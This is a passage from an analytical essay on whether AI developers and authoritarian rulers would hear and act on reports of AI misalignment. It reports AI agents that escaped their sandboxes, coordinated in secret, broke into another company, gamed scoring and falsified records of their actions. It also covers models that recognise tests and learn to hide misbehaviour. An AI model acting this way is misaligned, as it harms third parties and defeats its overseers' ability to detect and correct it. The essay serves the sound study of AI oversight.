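A model's ability to recognise tests matters much less if it doesn't change how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in compliance with requests between when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. It also cites a finding that models'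 remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

A model's remarks about being tested may be the wrong thing to look at. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that what a model has learned about tests may make it behave more safely in them even when it never mentions them. Researchers have lacked a way of knowing when this happens, so the paper proposes practising on a model trained to leave a marker whenever it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

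A developer in this position has the same difficulty as the ruler watching a cheering crowd. Suppose he thinks a system is 90 per cent likely to be well aligned. A well-aligned system always passes his test, and a misaligned one passes with probability q. After a pass, his confidence should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1q). If q is 0.1, because the system rarely recognises tests, his confidence rises to about 99 per cent. If q is 0.9, because the system nearly always recognises them, his confidence rises only to about 91 per cent. Repeating the test a hundred times will not help much if the system can recognise it by the same clue every time.

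The condition r < pL describes an engineer who knows about a fault and is deciding whether to report it. When a system has passed every test, he may have only a suspicion to report. He would be asking his superiors to delay a release despite good results, so r might still be 2, while p might be only 0.02. With those values, he keeps quiet. A ruler who reduced r to zero by protecting him completely would hear the suspicion but still not know whether it was right. This is a more serious problem for the argument from need than the Soviet cases raised, because the specialists who knew about the reactor's rods had measurements to report.

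### How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe what the company's staff noticed and when.

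| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board | The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
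| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the tests and investigate |
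| 20 July | Stolen login details that the agents had stored matched ones Hugging Face had found missing | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and the victim announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended, and even then it concerned a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made its part in the break-in public on 21 July. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) lists late signals among the ways people lose control of a system.

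Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff hid the warnings out of fear, though a company's account of its own failure is weak evidence on that point. Several people saw part of the problem, but until 19 July nothing they saw seemed serious enough to end the tests.

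OpenAI already had software that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is rather generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They soon found a way to produce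 the expected answers, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts assessed contained falsifications, all small. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. Still, an investigator who relies on such records is relying on evidence that the agents under investigation may have falsified.

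OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI shut down the model that had driven the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI says this work had a significant cost and delayed its research.

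### The commercial reason to look

The pause is good evidence for a more optimistic view of AI companies. Customers will not pay for a coding system that fakes its results, let alone one that attacks other companies. On this view, much misalignment is a product defect, and a developer wants to know about it for the same reason Korolev wanted to know about a faulty valve. Research on misalignment would then be part of making AI useful, and a developer would not need to value safety for its own sake to fund it.

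METR found some support for this in its examination of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about incidents inside the company. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

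For the same reason, customers also get protections that the July tests lacked. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

However, the commercial motive gives developers a reason to fix only the faults that customers notice and dislike. It does little to prevent flattery or faults that have not yet appeared. It can even favour a dangerous trait, because customers want an agent that keeps trying when a task is hard, and OpenAI names persistence as one cause of the attack. There were 198 exercises that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. A developer would like an agent to persist with hard tasks and give up on impossible ones, but the agent may not be able to tell them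 apart.

### Does fixing the visible faults remove the hidden ones?

Misalignment may show itself as a malfunction if both have the same cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training had rewarded it. If a model that learns to cheat in training is also more likely to misbehave when nobody is checking, fixing the exercises that rewarded cheating should reduce both problems. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, which could help in situations that no test has covered.

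A developer can also collect the failures he has caught and train the model until it no longer produces them. This is quicker but riskier. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that the model may learn to pass the tests that caught it, and may even learn to hide its misalignment instead of losing it. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that penalising attempts to evade oversight can lead a model to evade the monitoring instead. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* cites research on "unlearning", training meant to remove something a model has learned. In that research, a few steps of further training brought the unwanted behaviour back, so the unlearning can't have fully removed it.

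A fall in visible misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR writes that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. China's central government faced the same ambiguity in 1959, when local officials who had reported grain shortages began to say that the shortages were under control.

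Someone who worries when models misbehave, and worries more when they stop, can't be reassured without another way to tell whether the misbehavior has been fixed or hidden. METR thinks an outside test before release can't establish this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Another approach is to measure something that a model cannot easily disguise. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* develops a method based on how fast a model learns. Researchers briefly train the model on examples of bad behaviour, which it should pick up faster if it already has that behaviour hidden inside it. This is a little like Alexandrov's proof that his metal was plutonium because it stayed warm all night, but the method is much less certain because its reliability depends heavily on how much of the model the researchers retrain.

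### Whether failures stay small enough to learn from

Korolev's early missiles failed over thinly populated country, and he was able to lose several before one reached Kamchatka. AI developers have also mostly been able to learn from failures that did limited damage. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of agents at large AI companies doing what their users did not want, escaping from tests or fabricating results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot", says that its own customers' data was unaffected.

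But OpenAI had already had smaller warnings. After the outage in early July, its staff closed the gaps that the agents had used, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day after testing resumed. The staff had repaired the software without recognising that agents in separate tests were working together. Under rules tightened since the attack, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI also seems to have become more cautious about releases, since it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The model showed that fault while under test, so the result is little evidence about faults it might show only elsewhere.

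The size of past failures is also a poor guide to the size of the next one. The fuel in an R-7 limited the damage it could do on the pad, but the damage an agent can do depends on its abilities, which are growing, and on what its owner has connected it to. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could one day irreversibly escape human control. Some think that systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch them first, while others think that even human extinction is plausible. People might be unable to hold an inquiry after a failure that severe.

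In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own long enough to cause such a loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up a joint attack on another company for about three days, though they were still far from escaping human control. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert, but the tests had already been running for nearly two weeks.

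## Would a ruler who needs AI tolerate reports of misalignment?

Suppose an engineer has found evidence that an AI system is acting against the ruler who owns it. The argument from need then depends on four further claims. These are that the ruler wants to hear this, that he can tell a true warning from sabotage or a rival's intrigue, that acting on the warning would harm him less than ignoring it, and that the engineer believed beforehand that reporting it was safe. A ruler has good reason to want such a report, at least when the system threatens him personally, but he will find it much harder to convince engineers that they can safely make one.

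There seems to be no public case of an authoritarian ruler receiving a report of AI misalignment from his own engineers. This is weak evidence either way, because a government would probably keep such a report secret. Authoritarian governments' statements about AI and their responses to other bad news are better evidence of how one would respond.

### Why a ruler might want to know

Stalin risked having a bomb that failed to explode. A ruler who depends on a sufficiently capable AI system also risks being deceived and replaced by it, which gives him a motive Stalin lacked to hear about its faults.

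The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are especially exposed to this danger. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, quotes his view that they are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". An AI system trying to take power in a democracy would have to get past a parliament, courts and a free press, while in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one suspicious man. Fear, his usual method of control, does not work on software. Harari compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, whose guard commander, Sejanus, controlled what information reached him and therefore much of what he did.

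Harari imagines an AI system warning a dictator in the middle of the night that his defence minister is about to murder him, and asking permission to kill the minister first. The dictator may be dead by morning if he refuses, but if he agrees, he is letting the system decide whom he kills. He would badly need an engineer who could tell him whether the system had ever made up a plot.

Harari used to stress the opposite danger. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, criticises a 2018 essay in which Harari argued that AI could help dictatorships by making it an advantage to concentrate all information in one place. The two views are compatible, since the same system could strengthen a ruler against his subjects and make him dependent on the information it gave him.

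Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and has his own AI company, sees hope in a ruler's desire to stay in power. After visiting China in May 2023, he said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could take power from the Communist Party. He thought the warning "resonated", the South China Morning Post reported, because no government wants a machine to unseat it. On this view, a regime that cares above all about control will insist on AI it can control.

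Musk is the source for this conversation, and he admitted to having "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a factory. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman in the same public discussion, was less sure of Beijing's intentions, according to the reporter Anna Edgerton. Chinese leaders also lost nothing by listening to Musk, a foreign investor talking about a machine that did not exist. But an engineer reporting a fault would be talking about a machine the government had already paid for and perhaps praised.

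### Loyal to whom?

A ruler and his engineers may mean different things by misalignment. Bengio and colleagues note that whose intentions matter depends on the context, and may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. A ruler will probably assume that his own intentions are the ones that matter.

Suppose an AI system that directs armed police drones refuses an order to fire into a crowd. If its developers trained it to refuse unlawful killings, it has done what they intended, but the ruler will call it misaligned and tell them to correct it. If it fires whenever he orders it to, he will take an engineer's warning that it would kill anybody on command as confirmation that it works.

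A ruler may even want AI mainly for its obedience. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that autocrats still rely on henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state's dependence on people protects its citizens, partly because the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains the worst abuses. If AI replaced people in the administration, the economy and the army, much of that protection could disappear. A ruler who wanted AI for its obedience would be eager to know if it had disobeyed him, but he would not be interested in the danger it posed to everyone else.

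The ruler would also want to know if his AI had what researchers who study AI-enabled coups call a secret loyalty. The head of a laboratory, for example, might train a system to serve the ruler in every ordinary task but to help the laboratory head in a crisis. Only a few engineers could discover this, and they would have to accuse their own boss to report it.

Harari describes another difficulty, which is that a dictatorship's actions don't match its words. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and forbids censorship. A chatbot that took this literally would tell users that they could criticise the president. Engineers would have to train it to follow the real rules, which officials avoid stating. An engineer who reported the fault accurately would have to write that the state does not honour its constitution, and the memo might later be used against them.

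### What China's government wants to control

China has the most advanced AI industry of any authoritarian state, and its leaders often speak of keeping the technology under control. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, lists the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In November 2024 Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

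An engineer at a Chinese company who worries about losing control of a system can quote these official statements to support his concern, as Soviet physicists could quote dialectical materialism to support relativity. But the statements are general, and the rules about political content are much more specific.

In July 2023 China issued interim measures for generative AI. TechCentral reported that they cleared the way for Chinese companies to offer such services, and that the foreign ministry called for international standards based on broad consensus. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it is not supposed to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of the test questions it is supposed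 to answer.

Companies have adapted their products to such demands. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* finds that models from DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, increasingly answer political questions with stock official phrases. To the government, this makes the models better aligned. But they might still cheat on programming tasks or conceal what they had done, and a test of political answers would not detect either fault.

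The government also collects information about AI systems. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a registry that the internet regulator set up in March 2022. Major platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of those systems and carry out their own assessments. They must update the filings when the systems change, and a major change can lead to a security review. An engineer could use such a filing to report a fault, but the company writes its own assessment, and the registry began as a way to supervise what the public sees.

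Scientists have a more senior channel in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of several institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the association's claim to have government support is credible, but that its exact relationship with the government is unclear. A respected scientist could probably use the association to warn leaders about AI in general, but it would be less useful to a junior engineer who had found a problem with a particular military system.

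### Telling a warning from sabotage

Beria had to decide whether his scientists were lying about plutonium. A ruler who hears that his AI system is misaligned has to consider that the engineer may be mistaken, working for a foreign power, or trying to damage a rival laboratory. The report may also be an attempt to get the system switched off. For example, if the system watches his generals for signs of a plot, a general who was planning one would benefit from a false report that shut it down for a week.

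Fear among engineers makes this problem worse. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerously misaligned. If it is, an honest engineer will report it with probability h. If it is not, there is still a 20 per cent chance that somebody will send a false warning, out of error or malice. After receiving a warning, the ruler should think it true with probability

0.05h / (0.05h + 0.95 × 0.2).

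The chance that a warning is true is about 19 per cent if engineers feel safe and h is 0.9, but about 7 per cent if they are afraid and h is 0.3. Frightened engineers send fewer true warnings, while people with a powerful patron or a grudge may keep sending false ones. The ruler therefore has more reason to distrust each warning, and if he punishes the senders, h falls further.

He has one advantage over Stalin because an AI model is software. He can give an exact copy to a second team and ask them to reproduce the fault, whereas Stalin could not copy Siberia for a second team of geologists. Suppose the second team would reproduce a real fault 80 per cent of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5 per cent of the time. If they confirmed the warning, the probability that it was true would rise from 7 per cent to about 56 per cent. If they found nothing, it would fall to under 2 per cent.

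This works well for cheating on a particular task, where an engineer can supply the instructions that produced it, but badly for a system that recognises when it is being tested. If the second team had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a real fault, their failure to find it would leave the ruler's estimate at about 7 per cent, almost where it started. An honest engineer could not then clear himself of suspicion.

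The ruler may also have trouble telling a fault in the system from misconduct by the people who run it. During the pandemic, China gave its citizens digital health codes, and a red code could keep a person at home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest after a bank scandal, and their codes turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that local officials had reportedly changed the codes to stop the protest. Someone in Beijing who saw only the codes could have mistaken this for a software error, and the officials responsible would have had a strong motive to encourage that belief.

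Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local authorities may suppress such systems' alerts if leaders want stability, or exaggerate the threat to prove their loyalty if leaders want vigilance. Private suppliers may also overstate how reliable their products are. An engineer's report of misalignment might therefore reach the ruler alongside a supplier's assurance that the system works well and a local official's statistics supporting that assurance.

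Independent inspectors could help him decide, but he is least likely to have them in the security services and armed forces, where he needs them most. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for surveillance or security in six countries, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States. They found that centralised systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly there. Democracies have this problem too, but a dictator who keeps inspectors out of his security services has no parliament or newspaper that might find the fault instead.

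The ruler could try to judge the engineer rather than the report, perhaps by using AI to look for signs of disloyalty. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why this would go wrong. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. An engineer who has been copying files and meeting colleagues in private to investigate a fault could easily be one of them. The ruler also couldn't rely on the system's assessment if it were the same system the engineer was reporting.

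### Faults that the ruler has caused

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem." People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the data AI could learn from contain less dissent. The more a government represses its citizens, the worse its AI becomes at detecting what they really think.

Farrell describes how Yang tested this. Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo, using a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. The model was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Censors would most need the model in times of crisis, but *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, which reproduces Yang's summary of the research, reports that its accuracy fell further at those times, when people revealed their true preferences.

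More posts of the same kind hardly helped. Farrell says that adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved the model significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, likewise argue that data from democracies are valuable to AI used for repression. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more doubtful about this remedy. People inside China use puns and coded phrases that are rare on foreign platforms, and he cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the bias. These findings can both be right if foreign posts improve a censorship model without fully correcting its bias.

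A model that misses coded dissent isn't strictly misaligned, because it lacks the knowledge to do what the censors want. But the engineer who discovers the problem has the awkward task of telling the government that its censorship has damaged its censorship software. He can make this easier by recommending a technical remedy, foreign data, and not mentioning less repression as an alternative.

The same process could produce real misalignment. In a dictatorship, the people who rate a model's answers during training may be afraid to give a low rating to an answer that praises one of the ruler's failing policies. When the ruler later asks the model whether the policy is working, it answers yes. An engineer might easily trace this to the raters, but there is no quick technical fix, and he would have to explain that the raters were afraid of the ruler.

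Kapitsa got into trouble because he blamed the man in charge of the project. An engineer reporting AI misalignment could be careful, respectful and strictly technical, and still reach a conclusion that blames the person in charge.

### What it costs to act

Even a ruler who believes a warning may decide not to act on it. Let P be the probability that the warning is true, H the harm a misaligned system would do if he did nothing, and C the loss from acting. He should act when PH is greater than C. If H is 10 and C is 1, he will ignore a warning he thinks is 7 per cent likely to be true and act on one he thinks is 56 per cent likely. If a race with another country raises C to 6, he will ignore both.

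The case for optimism is that H may be far larger than this. A minister who ignores a warning about a reactor can expect other people to die, whereas a ruler who ignores a warning about his own AI could lose power or his life. If the ruler sets H at 100, even the weaker warning is worth acting on during the race.

But switching off the system may also endanger him personally. Once it pays his soldiers, watches his rivals and drafts his orders, he can't manage without it for long, especially if he has dismissed the officials who used to do this work. The Soviet government had a similar problem with the RBMK reactors, which were hard to shut down because they supplied so much electricity. As he depends more on the system, both H and C rise, and nobody can say in general which will rise faster.

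The ruler has options between shutting the AI down and doing nothing. He could go back to an earlier version, take away its control of weapons or have an official approve its orders. These measures require him to give up fairly little, so a cautious ruler might take them even on a weak warning. But they are also easy to abandon after a year without problems, and an official who has approved 10,000 correct orders will probably not read the next one very carefully.

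China's record suggests that a ruler's willingness to give up growth for control changes over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that control and growth have competed in the country's AI policy since 2017, and that the balance has shifted in cycles with how China saw its own technology and economy. If so, leaders might receive the same report of misalignment better in a year when they felt secure than in one when they thought they were falling behind.

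CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. It starts with Chernobyl, which it attributes to a failure of simple safety measures made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling." The comparison is fair for the Soviet government's response to the explosion but weaker for the years before, when managers neglected the control rods much as NASA neglected the shuttle's seals. A ruler might likewise fail to act on a report of misalignment because of money and schedule, pressures that are not specific to authoritarian governments.

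### AI companies as a comparison

AI companies also need AI to work, and they have begun to face these decisions. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's staff had found the fault before any customer saw it, and its leaders acted on the finding. This is the best evidence that an organisation that needs AI can act on reports of misalignment.

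Anthropic provides evidence on the other side. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its founders were worried about the dangers of AI, but competition still led the company to drop its promise. A ruler in a race with a hostile state would feel at least as much pressure, and he could change his policy without publishing it.

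A company can be willing to hear bad news from its own engineers and still be slow to tell the people affected. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI made its decision about Astra under pressures that a ruler would mostly escape. Its customers can go to a competitor, its investors can sell, and its employees can resign and talk to journalists. Courts and legislators can demand its documents. Hugging Face, as an independent company, was free to announce July's break-in. In a dictatorship, the victim might have been a state bank whose director would have needed permission to announce anything.

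A ruler would have some advantages over the companies. He has no domestic competitors, so he could order every laboratory in the country to stop using a dangerous training method on the same day. He might also learn of a fault from a foreign government, for example if his system attacked a hospital abroad and that country complained. But he might equally dismiss the complaint as propaganda, and his own engineers would have to decide whether to tell him it was true.

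### Whether engineers would believe a promise of safety

A ruler who understood all this might announce that he would never punish anyone for reporting misalignment. The promise would help him only if engineers believed it, but he could break it once he had a report, and no court would stop him.

Let s be an engineer's estimate of the chance that the ruler will punish him for reporting a fault. As before, p is the chance that the fault is exposed if he says nothing. Suppose the punishment is the same in both cases, say 15 years in prison for treason, and that an engineer who reports a fault is not punished again if it later causes harm. He will then report it only if s is less than p. For a coding system that cheats, p might be 0.9, so he will report it even if he has very little faith in the ruler. For a fault that appears only in rare conditions, p might be 0.05, so he will report it only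 if he is more than 95 per cent sure that the ruler will keep his promise.

Few engineers in a dictatorship will be that sure. They will know about cases such as the treason convictions of the Russian hypersonics specialists. Engineers who work on AI are also easier to accuse of disloyalty than those who work on other machines. Investigators may suspect carelessness or sabotage when a missile explodes, but if an AI system disobeys the ruler, they will ask who taught it to, and the person who reported the disobedience may well have helped to train it.

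Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that no regime can put an AI agent on trial or frighten it into obeying. Harari makes the same point about fear. Veitch expects authoritarian states that lose control of AI to keep finding enemies to punish, but he thinks these people will be "human scapegoats", while the real causes remain out of reach. This is bad for engineers, because a ruler who wants to punish somebody for what a machine did can only punish people.

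A ruler can also accept a message and still punish the people who sent it. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's strict pandemic controls. On 7 December, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Economic strain contributed to the policy change, and a street protest is a much more public challenge than an engineer's memo. Still, an engineer who remembered the protests could reasonably expect his ruler to fix the system and also arrest him.

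Secret reports would be safer for the ruler and perhaps for the engineer. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls whose results only officials see, so that they can learn what people think without people learning it from one another. A ruler could likewise let AI engineers write directly to a small office he controls. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee, since perhaps only five people in the country would have had the access needed to find a particular fault. Secrecy would also stop other laboratories from learning about the fault, as it stopped Soviet plant managers from learning the real causes of the 1975 accident at Leningrad.

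A ruler could best convince engineers that honest reports are safe by letting them see somebody report a serious fault and prosper. He would have to do this more than once, preferably for someone without fame or powerful friends, because everyone already knew that Khariton was safe. He would also have to keep the laboratory run by people who understood the reports. But a ruler who has just learned that his AI may be working against him is likely to put men he trusts in charge of it. Because of the trade-off between loyalty and competence, those men may be the least able to judge whether the next warning is true.
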